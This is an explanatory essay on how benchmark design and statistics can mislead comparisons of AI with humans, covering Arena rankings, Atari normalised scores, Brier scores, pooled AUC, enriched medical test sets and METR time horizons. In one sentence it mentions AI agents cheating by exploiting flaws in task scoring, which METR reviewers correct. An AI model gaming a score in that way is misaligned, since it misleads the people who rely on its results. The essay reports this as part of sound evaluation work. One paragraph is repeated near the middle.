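On Arena, a public website, users see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) studied about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and predicts how often one will beat another from the difference between their scores. They fitted it once to all the votes and then separately to 388 groups of votes, such as those for one language, one type of task or a combination of the two.

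The global ranking gave the winning answer a probability of at least 70% in only about a tenth of the votes. On Arena's website in May 2026, just 50 points separated the first model from the fiftieth. By the standard formula, the first would beat the fiftieth about 57% of the time. Moondra and colleagues give 53%, but both figures are close to 50%. Rankings for a single language or language family separated the models much more clearly, and some differed sharply from the global one. Grok-4 was among the top five models globally but came last in the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

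Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Moondra and colleagues report that most decisive votes cancel out (nearly two-thirds in one place, 72% in another), meaning that each vote for model A over model B is matched by a vote for B over A. But votes would cancel even if language made no difference. If 60% of users in every language preferred A, 40 of every 100 votes would go to B and cancel 40 of A's, so 80% would cancel. They also propose replacing the global ranking with a set of five rankings. At least one of the five predicts the winner well enough in over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking alone. That comparison overstates the set's advantage, because even two exactly opposite rankings would together "predict" almost any vote. The comparison with random groups is more convincing. Rankings by language separated the models much more than rankings fitted to randomly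 chosen votes did, and also much more than rankings by type of task. The global ranking therefore seems to hide real differences between languages, but grouping the votes by task alone would hardly have revealed them.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues looked for similar problems in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models from five families. They wanted to know how evenly a model performs across the topics of a benchmark. Their method has four steps:

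1. Sort the questions into groups automatically, putting together questions for which the model spreads its probabilities over possible answers in a similar way.
2. Calculate the model's accuracy sᵢ in each group and its overall accuracy μ.
3. Multiply each group's share of the questions by exp(−((sᵢ − μ)/b)²), which is 1 when the group's accuracy equals the overall accuracy and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The constant b sets how fast it falls. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
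4. Calculate the entropy of these numbers, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and divide it by the largest possible value. The result, called Harmony, runs from 0 to 1.

They then removed questions that were very similar to others, up to half of a benchmark when its Harmony was low and as few as 5% when it was high. Accuracy stayed about the same on the high-Harmony benchmarks and changed significantly on the low-Harmony ones. This suggests that repetitive questions had distorted some overall scores, although the low-Harmony scores could also have changed more because more questions were removed.

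Harmony is an imperfect guide to whether weights matter. Suppose a model gets 70% on each of two topics, one with 90% of the questions and the other with 10%. Any weighting gives 70%, yet Harmony is only 0.47 because the topics differ in size. Now suppose the topics are the same size and the model gets 90% on one and 50% on the other. Both scores are 20 points from the average, so step 3 treats them alike and Harmony is 1, the maximum, even though the total could be anything from 50% to 90% depending on the weights. The problem is most obvious with only two topics, but readers need the topic scores to tell whether weights matter.

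A more varied benchmark doesn't solve the problem either. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treated tasks as voters and models as candidates. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the models' order varied from task to task, the more easily trivial changes altered the final ranking.

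Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points on one task and trails by 6 on another, so A has the higher average. If errors in the first task's answer key halve the gaps between models on that task, A's lead there falls to 5 points and B has the higher average. A would still have won if it had led on both tasks. A benchmark with varied tasks measures more than one with similar tasks, but its ranking is less stable and depends more on its designers' choices.

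### Scores relative to a human player

Some tasks have no common scale. A good score is a few dozen points in one video game and hundreds of thousands in another, so averaging raw scores would let the second game decide everything. Researchers therefore often use a human-normalised score:

(AI score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The random score is what a program gets by pressing buttons at random. A result of 0% means no better than random play, and 100% means as good as the human.

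Suppose an AI has ratios of 20, 0.5 and 0.5 on three games. It plays one game 20 times as well as the human and the other two half as well. Common ways of combining these ratios lead to very different headlines:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 700% |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 171% |
| Mean after capping each ratio at 100% | 67% |
| Median | 50% |
| Games in which the AI beats the human | 1 of 3 |

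Someone could use the mean to claim that the AI is seven times as good as a human, or the median to claim that it is half as good. One extreme ratio can outweigh all the others in the mean, which would be above 200% even if the AI did no better than random play on two of the games. The median has the opposite weakness, because it stays at 50% whether the best ratio is 0.6 or 2,000.

The best-known use of these scores is in research on games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced DQN, a program that learned 49 games from the screen image and the score. The human baseline was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. DQN reached at least 75% of the tester's score on 29 games. It scored 2,539% on Video Pinball, 1,707% on Boxing and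 1,327% on Breakout, but 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must explore for a long time before earning any points. If DQN had scored 0% on every game except Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout, its mean across the 49 games would still have been 114%.

A ratio can also be large because the human baseline is low. In Boxing, DQN scored 71.8 points, the tester 4.3 and random play 0.1, so the numerator is 71.7 and the denominator is 4.2. If the tester had scored four more points, DQN's result would have dropped from 1,707% to 874%.

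Later researchers usually reported the median over a larger set of 57 games. DQN scored 79% by that measure, and Rainbow, a 2017 program that combined several improvements to DQN, scored 223%. But a median over 57 games gives little information about the 28 lowest scores.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Marin Toromanoff, Emilie Wirbel and Fabien Moutarde compared programs with human world records instead of a tester's average. They argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might not be accurate, and warned that small changes in the test settings, such as the time allowed per game, could change results considerably. On Breakout, DQN scored 401 points against the tester's 32, but the record is 864, so switching baselines cuts its human-normalized score from 1,327% to 46%. Both baselines are valid, but they represent different levels of play: a competent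 player with a little practice, and the best score anyone has submitted.

DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the standard human baseline on all 57 games in 2020. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, had a higher mean (about 5,700% against 4,800%) and a higher median (about 2,400% against 1,900%), but it beat the baseline on only 51 games. The Agent57 paper therefore also reported a mean that capped each game at 100%, which gave Agent57 100% and MuZero about 90%. The cap stops a huge lead on Video Pinball from making up for a failure on Montezuma's Revenge. It also limits the mean to 100%, so a capped mean can show that a program has reached the baseline on every game, but not how far it exceeds it.

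### Averaging ratios and counting wins

Even without extreme values, the winner on an average of ratios can depend on which competitor is the reference. Suppose an AI scores twice as high as a human on one task and half as high on another. The AI-to-human ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the AI appears 25% better. The human-to-AI ratios are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so the human appears 25% better. Philip Fleming and John Wallace described this problem for computer speeds in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986). They recommended the geometric mean for ratios because it gives the same ranking whichever competitor is the reference. In this example, the geometric mean is 1 in both directions, so the AI and the human tie.

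The geometric mean gives a consistent answer, but not always a useful one. If an AI takes 1 minute on one job where a human takes 2, and 200 minutes on another where the human takes 100, the geometric mean of the ratios is again 1. But someone who needs both jobs done would wait 201 minutes for the AI and 102 for the human. James Smith raised this objection in 1988 and argued that a summary of computer speed should follow the total time. The geometric mean also falls to zero if any ratio is zero, as DQN's was on Montezuma's Revenge.

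Counting wins avoids ratios but, like averaging ranks, ignores the size of each lead. An AI that beats humans by 1 point on two tasks and loses by 30 on a third wins two tasks to one, although its average is more than 9 points lower. The count also depends on how the testers divide the questions into tasks. If they split the third task into three subtasks and the humans win each of them, the humans lead three to two, even though no answers have changed. Win counts are most useful when scores on different tasks have no meaningful common scale, or as a check on whether a lead in the average comes from just one or two tasks.

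### The case for a single index

Defenders of single indices argue that the weights often matter little, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found that scores on 12 tests were strongly and positively correlated across 591 language models. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a single underlying dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation between models on standard benchmarks.

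The effect of such correlations on an index can be calculated. Suppose all tests have the same spread of scores and every pair has correlation r. Two indices with weights wᵢ and vᵢ then have the correlation

[r + (1 − r)Σwᵢvᵢ] / √([r + (1 − r)Σwᵢ²] × [r + (1 − r)Σvᵢ²])

One index might weight four tests equally, while another puts 70% on the first test and 10% on each of the others. If the correlation r between each pair of tests is 0.8, the two indices have a correlation of 0.97, so they rank most models in nearly the same order. If r is 0.2, the correlation between the indices drops to 0.81, and many more models change places.

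The argument works best for models that differ widely in general ability, such as a small model from 2023 and a large one from 2026. It is weaker for models with similar scores at the top of a leaderboard, because they differ little in general ability and their strengths on particular topics can decide the order. It also depends on which groups the designers average over, since model rankings on Arena differed much more by language than by task.

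High correlations between models reveal even less about AI against humans. They show that models tend to improve on different tests together, not that humans have the same pattern of strengths as models. In this hypothetical example, the two tests have a perfect correlation across the three models:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 30% |
| Model B | 50% | 60% |
| Model C | 80% | 90% |
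| Humans | 70% | 100% |

Model C beats B, and B beats A, however the two tests are weighted. But C leads the humans by 10 points on test 1 and trails them by 10 on test 2, so it beats them overall only if test 1 has more than half the weight. To find out whether a lead over humans depends on the weights, testers have to compare the AI with humans on each test, as the diagnosis study did with its two sets of cases.

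## Uneven base rates that look like skill

When the events in a set of questions are rare, a forecaster can get a good Brier score without any insight. Take a set with base rate b and a forecaster who gives "yes" the probability b every time. With probability b the answer is yes and the forecast scores (1 − b)². With probability 1 − b the answer is no and it scores b². The expected score is therefore

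b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b)

This comes to 0.25 for a base rate of 50%, 0.16 for 20%, 0.0475 for 5% and about 0.01 for 1%.

A program that answers "no" to every question with complete confidence does very differently on a balanced set and a skewed one:

| | Balanced set (50% yes) | Skewed set (5% yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of "always no" | 50% | 95% |
| Brier score of "always no" | 0.50 | 0.05 |
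| Brier score of forecasting the base rate | 0.25 | 0.0475 |

Suppose an AI scores 0.05 on the skewed set and human forecasters score 0.15 on the balanced one. The AI's score is a third of the humans', but it is slightly worse than the score from forecasting the base rate on every question in the skewed set. The humans' score is 40% better than that strategy would get on the balanced set.

Accuracy can mislead even when both sides answer the same skewed set of questions. If five of 100 questions resolve yes, a person who correctly predicts three of the five and raises four false alarms makes six mistakes and is 94% accurate. A program that answers no to every question is 95% accurate.

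### A forecaster who knows only the type of question

In a hypothetical test, half the questions ask whether a certain minister will leave office this month, and the other half ask whether a certain minister will still be in office at the end of the month. Ministers leave in 5% of cases, so the base rate for "yes" is 5% on the first kind of question and 95% on the second.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the ministers can still read the wording, and say 0.05 to the first kind of question and 0.95 to the second. The expected Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in each half. Over the whole test, half the answers are yes, so the pooled base rate is 0.5 and a reference forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. The skill score is

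1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81

or 81% of the greatest possible improvement. Within each half, the base rate is exactly what the forecaster said, so the skill score there is zero. Had the testers worded all the questions the first way, the pooled base rate would have been 5% and the overall skill score would have been zero too, for the same knowledge and the same Brier score.

The size of the effect depends on how far apart the base rates are. If bᵢ is the base rate in stratum i and b is the pooled one, then b(1 − b) equals the average of bᵢ(1 − bᵢ) plus the variance of the bᵢ. Knowing only the stratum therefore earns a skill score of

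variance of the bᵢ / b(1 − b)

For the ministers this is 0.45²/0.25 = 0.81. With base rates of 40% and 60% it would be only 0.04.

False skill also makes real differences look smaller. An AI that improved on the base rate by 20% in each half would score 0.038. Its skill score would be 85%, compared with 81% for the forecaster who only read the wording.

Some real question sets contain such cues. Paleka and colleagues examined yes-or-no questions that another team had generated from news articles and found shortcuts that let even weak classifiers answer more than 80% correctly.

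### Two islands and American rain

The idea that uneven base rates can look like skill comes from weather forecasting. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes how it arose from results that looked too good, including a high skill score that Hamill had published for wind forecasts five days ahead.

They simulated two islands on which forecasting is impossible. The daily maximum temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +α on the first island and −α on the second. The forecasts are random draws from the same two distributions, unconnected to the actual weather, and the event to forecast is a temperature above zero. At α = 0, both islands have a base rate of 50%, and three standard measures correctly showed no skill. As α grew, all three rose, and for very large values they rated the random forecasts as nearly perfect.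 (At α ≈ 1.64 the base rates are 95% and 5%, as for the ministers.)

Hamill and Juras then scored 25 winters of real forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the contiguous United States. They used the equitable threat score, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and should be 0 for random ones. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations. It was about 0.28 when they grouped the locations into six classes by how often it rains that much and averaged the classes' scores.

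Some of that difference is real skill. The forecasts were better in wet places, and the pooled score gives those places more weight because most of the events happen there. In another of Hamill and Juras's simulations, one island scored about 0, the other scored 0.53, and the pooled score was 0.50. Their paper, *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*, calls the general effect an example of Simpson's paradox, although in the island simulations pooling creates false skill without reversing which forecast scores better.

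### Pooled AUC

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item, such as an X-ray that shows pneumonia, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Rare events don't raise the AUC of the "always no" program, which gets 0.5 on any set because every pair is a tie. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) found that AUC varied less with the base rate than the other measures it compared, and *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) found no grounds for calling AUC misleading when positives are rare. Both papers address changes in the overall share of positives, but pooling groups with different base rates causes a separate problem.

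In the ministers test, 95% of the yeses come from the second half and 95% of the noes from the first. If we pair a random yes with a random no, the yes comes from the second half and the no from the first in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pairs. The forecaster who reads only the wording ranks all of these correctly. In another 9.5% of pairs, both questions come from the same half and the forecasts tie. A tie counts as half a correct ranking, so these pairs add 4.75%. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.95, although the AUC within each half is only 0.5.

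Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give the general formula:

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ AUCᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the share of pairs whose positive item comes from stratum i and whose negative item comes from stratum j, and AUCᵢⱼ is the share of those pairs in the right order. The terms with i = j are the scores within strata, and the rest compare items from different strata. Because of these cross terms, one side can have the higher AUC in every stratum and still have the lower AUC overall on the same items. This cannot happen with the Brier score, which is a weighted average of the scores within strata.

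In a hypothetical test, half the scans come from a specialist ward where 95% of patients have a disease, and half come from a screening clinic where 5% do. An AI recognises only where a scan was taken. A radiologist doesn't know where the scans come from, but when comparing an ill patient with a healthy one, gives the ill patient the higher score 80% of the time, wherever the two patients were scanned.

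| | AI | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| AUC in the ward | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| AUC in the clinic | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Pooled AUC | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The AI's ranking would help someone with a single queue of scans from both places, but it wouldn't help a doctor who works at only one of them. The radiologist could match the ranking by asking where each scan came from.

A reversal can happen even when base rates are equal. Suppose three radiologists each read a third of the scans, and each third has equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. The first gives marks of 1 and 2, the second 3 and 4, and the third 5 and 6. All three always give ill patients the higher of their two marks, so each has a perfect AUC. But two-thirds of the pairs in the pooled set involve two different radiologists, and only half of those are in the right order, so the pooled AUC is 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67. An AI that ranks 70% of all pairs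 correctly would beat the three radiologists together but lose to any two of them, whose pooled AUC would be at least 0.75.

The numbers follow a construction in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026). The paper proves that checking every mix that leaves out at least one group can still miss a reversal. It also looks for reversals in real data, using 35 automatic measures of a language model's uncertainty about 11,019 of its answers on four tasks. In the half of the data set aside for confirmation, one measure beat another on all four tasks in 239 pairs. In 66 of those pairs, some mix of the four tasks would put the losing measure ahead.

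Putting each measure on the same scale in every task removed all 66 reversals. Many reversals also depended on how the answers were marked. Of the 62 that Movahhedrad and colleagues found in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under three different definitions of a correct answer. In a second study, they compared four scores meant to flag an image classifier's errors on distorted photographs. In 15 of 18 comparisons, one score led the other in every family of distortions, and it kept that lead under every mix of families. So reversals are possible but far from inevitable, and neither study compared AI with humans.

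Strata can be as small as a single question. Researchers sometimes test whether features of a model's reasoning predict if its answer will be correct. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows that a predictor that uses only the question has an AUC of exactly 0.5 among repeated attempts at the same question, because it gives them all the same score. If the model attempts each question only once, there are no two attempts at the same question to compare, and the pooled AUC measures only how well the predictor sorts easy questions from hard ones.

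shows that a predictor which looks only at the question scores exactly 0.5 among repeated attempts at the same question, because it gives them all the same score. If the model attempts each question only once, there are no such pairs, and the pooled AUC measures nothing but how well the predictor sorts easy questions from hard ones.

### X-rays from different hospitals

The best-known medical case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They rebuilt CheXNet, a model whose 2017 paper had "Radiologist-Level Pneumonia Detection" in its title. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana.

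| Test images | AUC of a model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (not used in training) | 0.815 |

The AUCs at the two hospitals were 0.733 and 0.805, so a weighted average would lie between them. The pooled AUC is higher than both because it includes pairs of patients from different hospitals. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

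A separate model identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia model would exploit such differences between hospitals by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the same hospitals but was only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but they give no sign that the model had become better at recognising the disease.

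Some of the difference in rates came from labelling. Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues did not test radiologists, but a comparison on the pooled images would favour the model over a radiologist who judged only the lungs, because the model could also gain accuracy by recognising the hospital.

Later work has found the same problem elsewhere. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a classifier told four public X-ray collections apart almost perfectly. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* tested models that distinguish two types of lung cancer. When a hospital contributed only one type to the training data, the models made fewer errors on that type at that hospital and more on the other type. This suggests that they had learned to match the hospital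 to the label.

As a simple check, Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, calculate the AUC of a predictor that uses only which collection a recording comes from and how common depression is in that collection. For five collections with 590 speakers and depression rates from 11% to 52%, this AUC was 0.697. Five of the six speech models they tested scored lower than that on the pooled data, and all six scored below 0.5 on collections left out of their training. Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting 0.697 from a model's score, because the model may not use all the information that a recording's collection provides.

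They also removed speakers until every collection had a depression rate of about 19%, which brought the source-only AUC down to 0.501. The gap between pooled and left-out results fell from 0.206 to 0.023 for one of the two models they re-tested, and from 0.113 to −0.032 for the other. Removing the same number of speakers without changing the rates had almost no effect. Making the source harder to recognise is a less dependable remedy. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), it improved results at new hospitals in some cases but not others.

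### Test sets enriched with disease

In a reader study, doctors and an AI examine the same set of past cases. If 1% of patients have the disease, the organisers would need about 10,000 cases to include 100 ill patients. They often use a smaller set with a large share of ill patients instead, so the resulting error rates do not reflect ordinary practice.

Suppose an AI detects 90% of ill patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones, while doctors detect 80% and clear 97%. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct. For 10,000 patients:

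| | Enriched set (50% ill) | Ordinary practice (1% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| AI: correct and false alarms | 4,500 and 500 | 90 and 990 |
| AI: predictive value | 90% | 8% |
| Doctors: correct and false alarms | 4,000 and 150 | 80 and 297 |
| Doctors: predictive value | 96% | 21% |
| Accuracy, AI against doctors | 90% to 88.5% | 90% to 96.8% |

The AI is more accurate than the humans in the enriched set and less accurate in practice, although neither has changed. Accuracy is an average of the results for ill and healthy patients, weighted by the base rate. The AI leads by 10 points on ill patients and trails by 7 on healthy ones, so it is more accurate overall only if more than 7/17, or 41%, of patients are ill. A screening programme might still prefer the AI, which finds ten more ill patients per 10,000 people screened but raises 693 more false alarms. That choice depends on how much harm each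 kind of error does, which accuracy doesn't measure.

Zech and colleagues set a model trained on NIH images to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. Its predictive value was 40.1% at Mount Sinai and 1.5% at NIH, even though it cleared a slightly larger share of the healthy patients at NIH. At both sites, this value was only slightly above the share of patients with pneumonia.

The calculation assumes that detection rates stay the same when the base rate changes, but they may not. An enriched set can contain unusually obvious cases of disease, or healthy patients who are unusually easy to rule out. Easy negatives also raise AUC. In a geography example from *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025), distance from the nearest fault predicted where points lay on a map with an AUC of 0.89. Excluding areas more than 20 km from a fault lowered the AUC to 0.79. Enriched training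 data can also affect detection rates. *Deep-Learning-Based Assessment of Breast Arterial Calcification on Mammography*, a review, warns that algorithms trained on many positive cases may recognise extensive calcification but miss subtle disease. Doctors who expect half the patients to be ill may also judge borderline cases differently.

These causes are hard to separate in practice. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* reports AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 for an eye-disease system in internal tests, but an accuracy of 64.7% on 68 cases in a clinic. Normal eyes made up 21% of the internal test images and 51% of the clinic's cases. The paper ranks this difference in the share of normal eyes second among four likely causes of the drop, after the overlap of patients between the training and test images. AUC and accuracy are also different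 measures, so the drop is not as large as it looks. Base rates cause the same difficulty in tests of whether a language model refuses harmful requests, because such requests are much more common in the tests than in ordinary use.

### Rare events, coin flips and calibration

The b(1 − b) result also shows how much a forecaster can gain on each kind of question. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. Forecasting the base rates gives a Brier score of 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second, or about 0.149 overall. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the 50% questions scores (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. A forecaster who uses only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions gets a lower, and therefore better, score of (0.15 + 0.0475)/2, or about 0.10.

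This result is reasonable if a squared error matters equally on every question, but poor if the rare events are wars or pandemics. A benchmark that ranks by average Brier score will still favour the second forecaster.

Calibration has a different weakness, which is that a forecaster who knows less can score better. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals and a question about whether each one will become pope. Someone who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one of the five front-runners wins, which is 20%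 of them rather than 10%, and none of the other 95 cardinals does.

The Brier score instead favors the informed forecaster, who scores about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uninformed one (lower is better). A single conclave is a small sample, and the informed forecaster's 10% forecasts might prove accurate over many of them. Even then, the informed forecaster could at best match the uninformed one on calibration, because calibration doesn't measure how well a forecaster distinguishes likely winners from unlikely ones. An AI that has learned the base rates of common types of question can therefore be better calibrated than a human expert who knows much more about each question.

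### A reference forecast for each stratum

Hamill and Juras recommend comparing each forecast with the base rate of its own stratum, and give two ways to do this. One compares the overall Brier score with the average score from forecasting each stratum's base rate. The other calculates a skill score for each stratum and averages them. The table applies both to the example with rare events and coin flips, alongside the usual comparison with the pooled base rate of 27.5%.

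| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against pooled base rate | Skill against stratum base rates | Average of stratum skill scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.149 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.125 | 37% | 16% | 50% |
| Better on coin flips | 0.099 | 50% | 34% | 20% |

Both methods remove the false skill of the forecaster who knows only the base rates, but they rank the other two forecasters differently. The first keeps the Brier score's emphasis on uncertain events, while the second counts a given percentage improvement equally in both strata. Evaluators have to decide how much rare events should matter, because no reference forecast can determine that.

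When AI and humans answer the same questions, dividing both Brier scores by the same reference changes how large the lead looks but not who leads. Only averaging the skill scores from each stratum can change who leads. Stratum references matter more when the two sides answered different questions. For example, an AI's Brier score of 0.05 on rare events becomes a skill score of about −5%, while the humans' 0.15 on balanced questions becomes about 40%.

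Base rates can be hard to estimate. In a stratum of 20 questions with a true base rate of 5%, there is a 36% chance that every answer is no. A reference calculated from those answers would forecast 0 and score perfectly, and calculating the skill score would require dividing by zero. Even in less extreme cases, taking the base rate from the test's own answers makes the reference look too good, which makes the forecasters' skill scores too low. Hamill and Juras prefer a long independent record, which exists for rainfall but not for most political questions. The observed rate can also depend on when the testers count, because some questions can resolve to yes early but to no only at the deadline.

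They also suggest redefining the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere, for example by asking whether the temperature will exceed each island's median instead of zero. This removes the problem, but the new question may not be the one people care about. Before using any measure, they advise checking that it gives a pure base-rate forecast no credit for skill.

Base rates still differ within a stratum. If half the questions in the 5% stratum have a base rate of 1% and the other half 9%, a forecaster who can tell them apart earns a skill score of about 3% there. Finer strata reduce this effect but leave fewer questions for estimating each base rate. Some evaluators instead use a separate reference for every question, such as the price on a prediction market. Questions with the same base rate can also differ in difficulty. If half of a set of bills pass, their base rate is the same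 as that of heads in a coin toss, but a forecaster can predict the bills by counting the votes.

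## Short and long tasks, near and distant forecasts

Tasks that take longer are usually harder, as are forecasts that come due further in the future. Difficulty may rise faster for AI than for people, or the reverse, so when results are split by length, one side can lead on short tasks or near forecasts and trail on long or distant ones.

Suppose a person has a 15% chance of misunderstanding an unfamiliar task and a 0.1% chance at each step of making a mistake that ruins the result. Suppose an AI always understands the task but has a 1% chance of making such a mistake at each step. On a task with n steps, the AI succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ and the person with probability 0.85 × 0.999ⁿ.

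| Steps in the task | AI succeeds | Person succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 84% |
| 18 | 83% | 83% |
| 100 | 37% | 77% |

If 90 of 100 tasks have ten steps and the other ten have 100 steps, the AI scores 85% and the person 83%. With 80 short tasks and 20 long ones, the AI scores 80% and the person still scores 83%. The two tie when about 87% of the tasks are short. Test suites tend to contain many short tasks because they are cheaper to write, mark and give to people.

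### RE-Bench and its time budgets

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, found a real crossing of this kind in 2024. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues built RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and AI agents worked on the same problems. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting code, and 1 meant the result matched a strong reference solution.

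Wijk and colleagues compared AI and humans given equal total time. Each side could spend it on one long attempt or several shorter ones, and only the best attempt counted.

| Total time | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

The problems were the same in every row, so someone could have used this experiment to report a large win for either AI or humans by choosing the time limit. Both large ratios need careful interpretation. Many experts had barely improved on the starting code after two hours, and a low human score makes any ratio to it large, as with the games tester's 4.3 points in Boxing. The experts' 32-hour result is the best of four eight-hour attempts, which makes it closer to a panel of experts than to one expert working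 for four days.

The agents in that study used models from 2024, and the crossing point has since moved a long way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that current models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

Humans kept a lead on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap seems to be closing, since METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, against "clearly below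 the bar" for models a year earlier. Both findings could hold if a borderline design is competent but still not worth using. Among METR's tasks, whether a computer can check the answer may now be a better guide than task length to whether AI or humans do better. A suite of only checkable tasks leaves out the kinds of task where humans lead.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure turns length into the score itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

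1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for errors.
2. The AI agent attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the results.
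3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0%, to predict the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

In symbols, if t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where k sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the fraction is 1/2, whatever the value of k.

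An agent that completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks has odds of success of 4 to 1 at 15 minutes and 1 to 4 at 240 minutes. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it crosses 50% at the geometric mean of the two lengths, √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. The odds fall by a factor of 16 as the length grows by the same factor, so k is 1 and each doubling of length halves the odds.

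| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

Unlike an average success rate, the horizon does not depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose one suite has 60 tasks of 15 minutes, 30 of one hour and 10 of four hours, and the agent averages 65% on it. On another suite, with 10, 30 and 60 tasks of those lengths, the agent averages 35%. Both suites give a horizon of one hour, because the curve describes success at each length, regardless of how many tasks have that length. The horizon is also easier to interpret than a percentage, and it can keep growing as long as testers add longer tasks, while a success rate stops at 100%.

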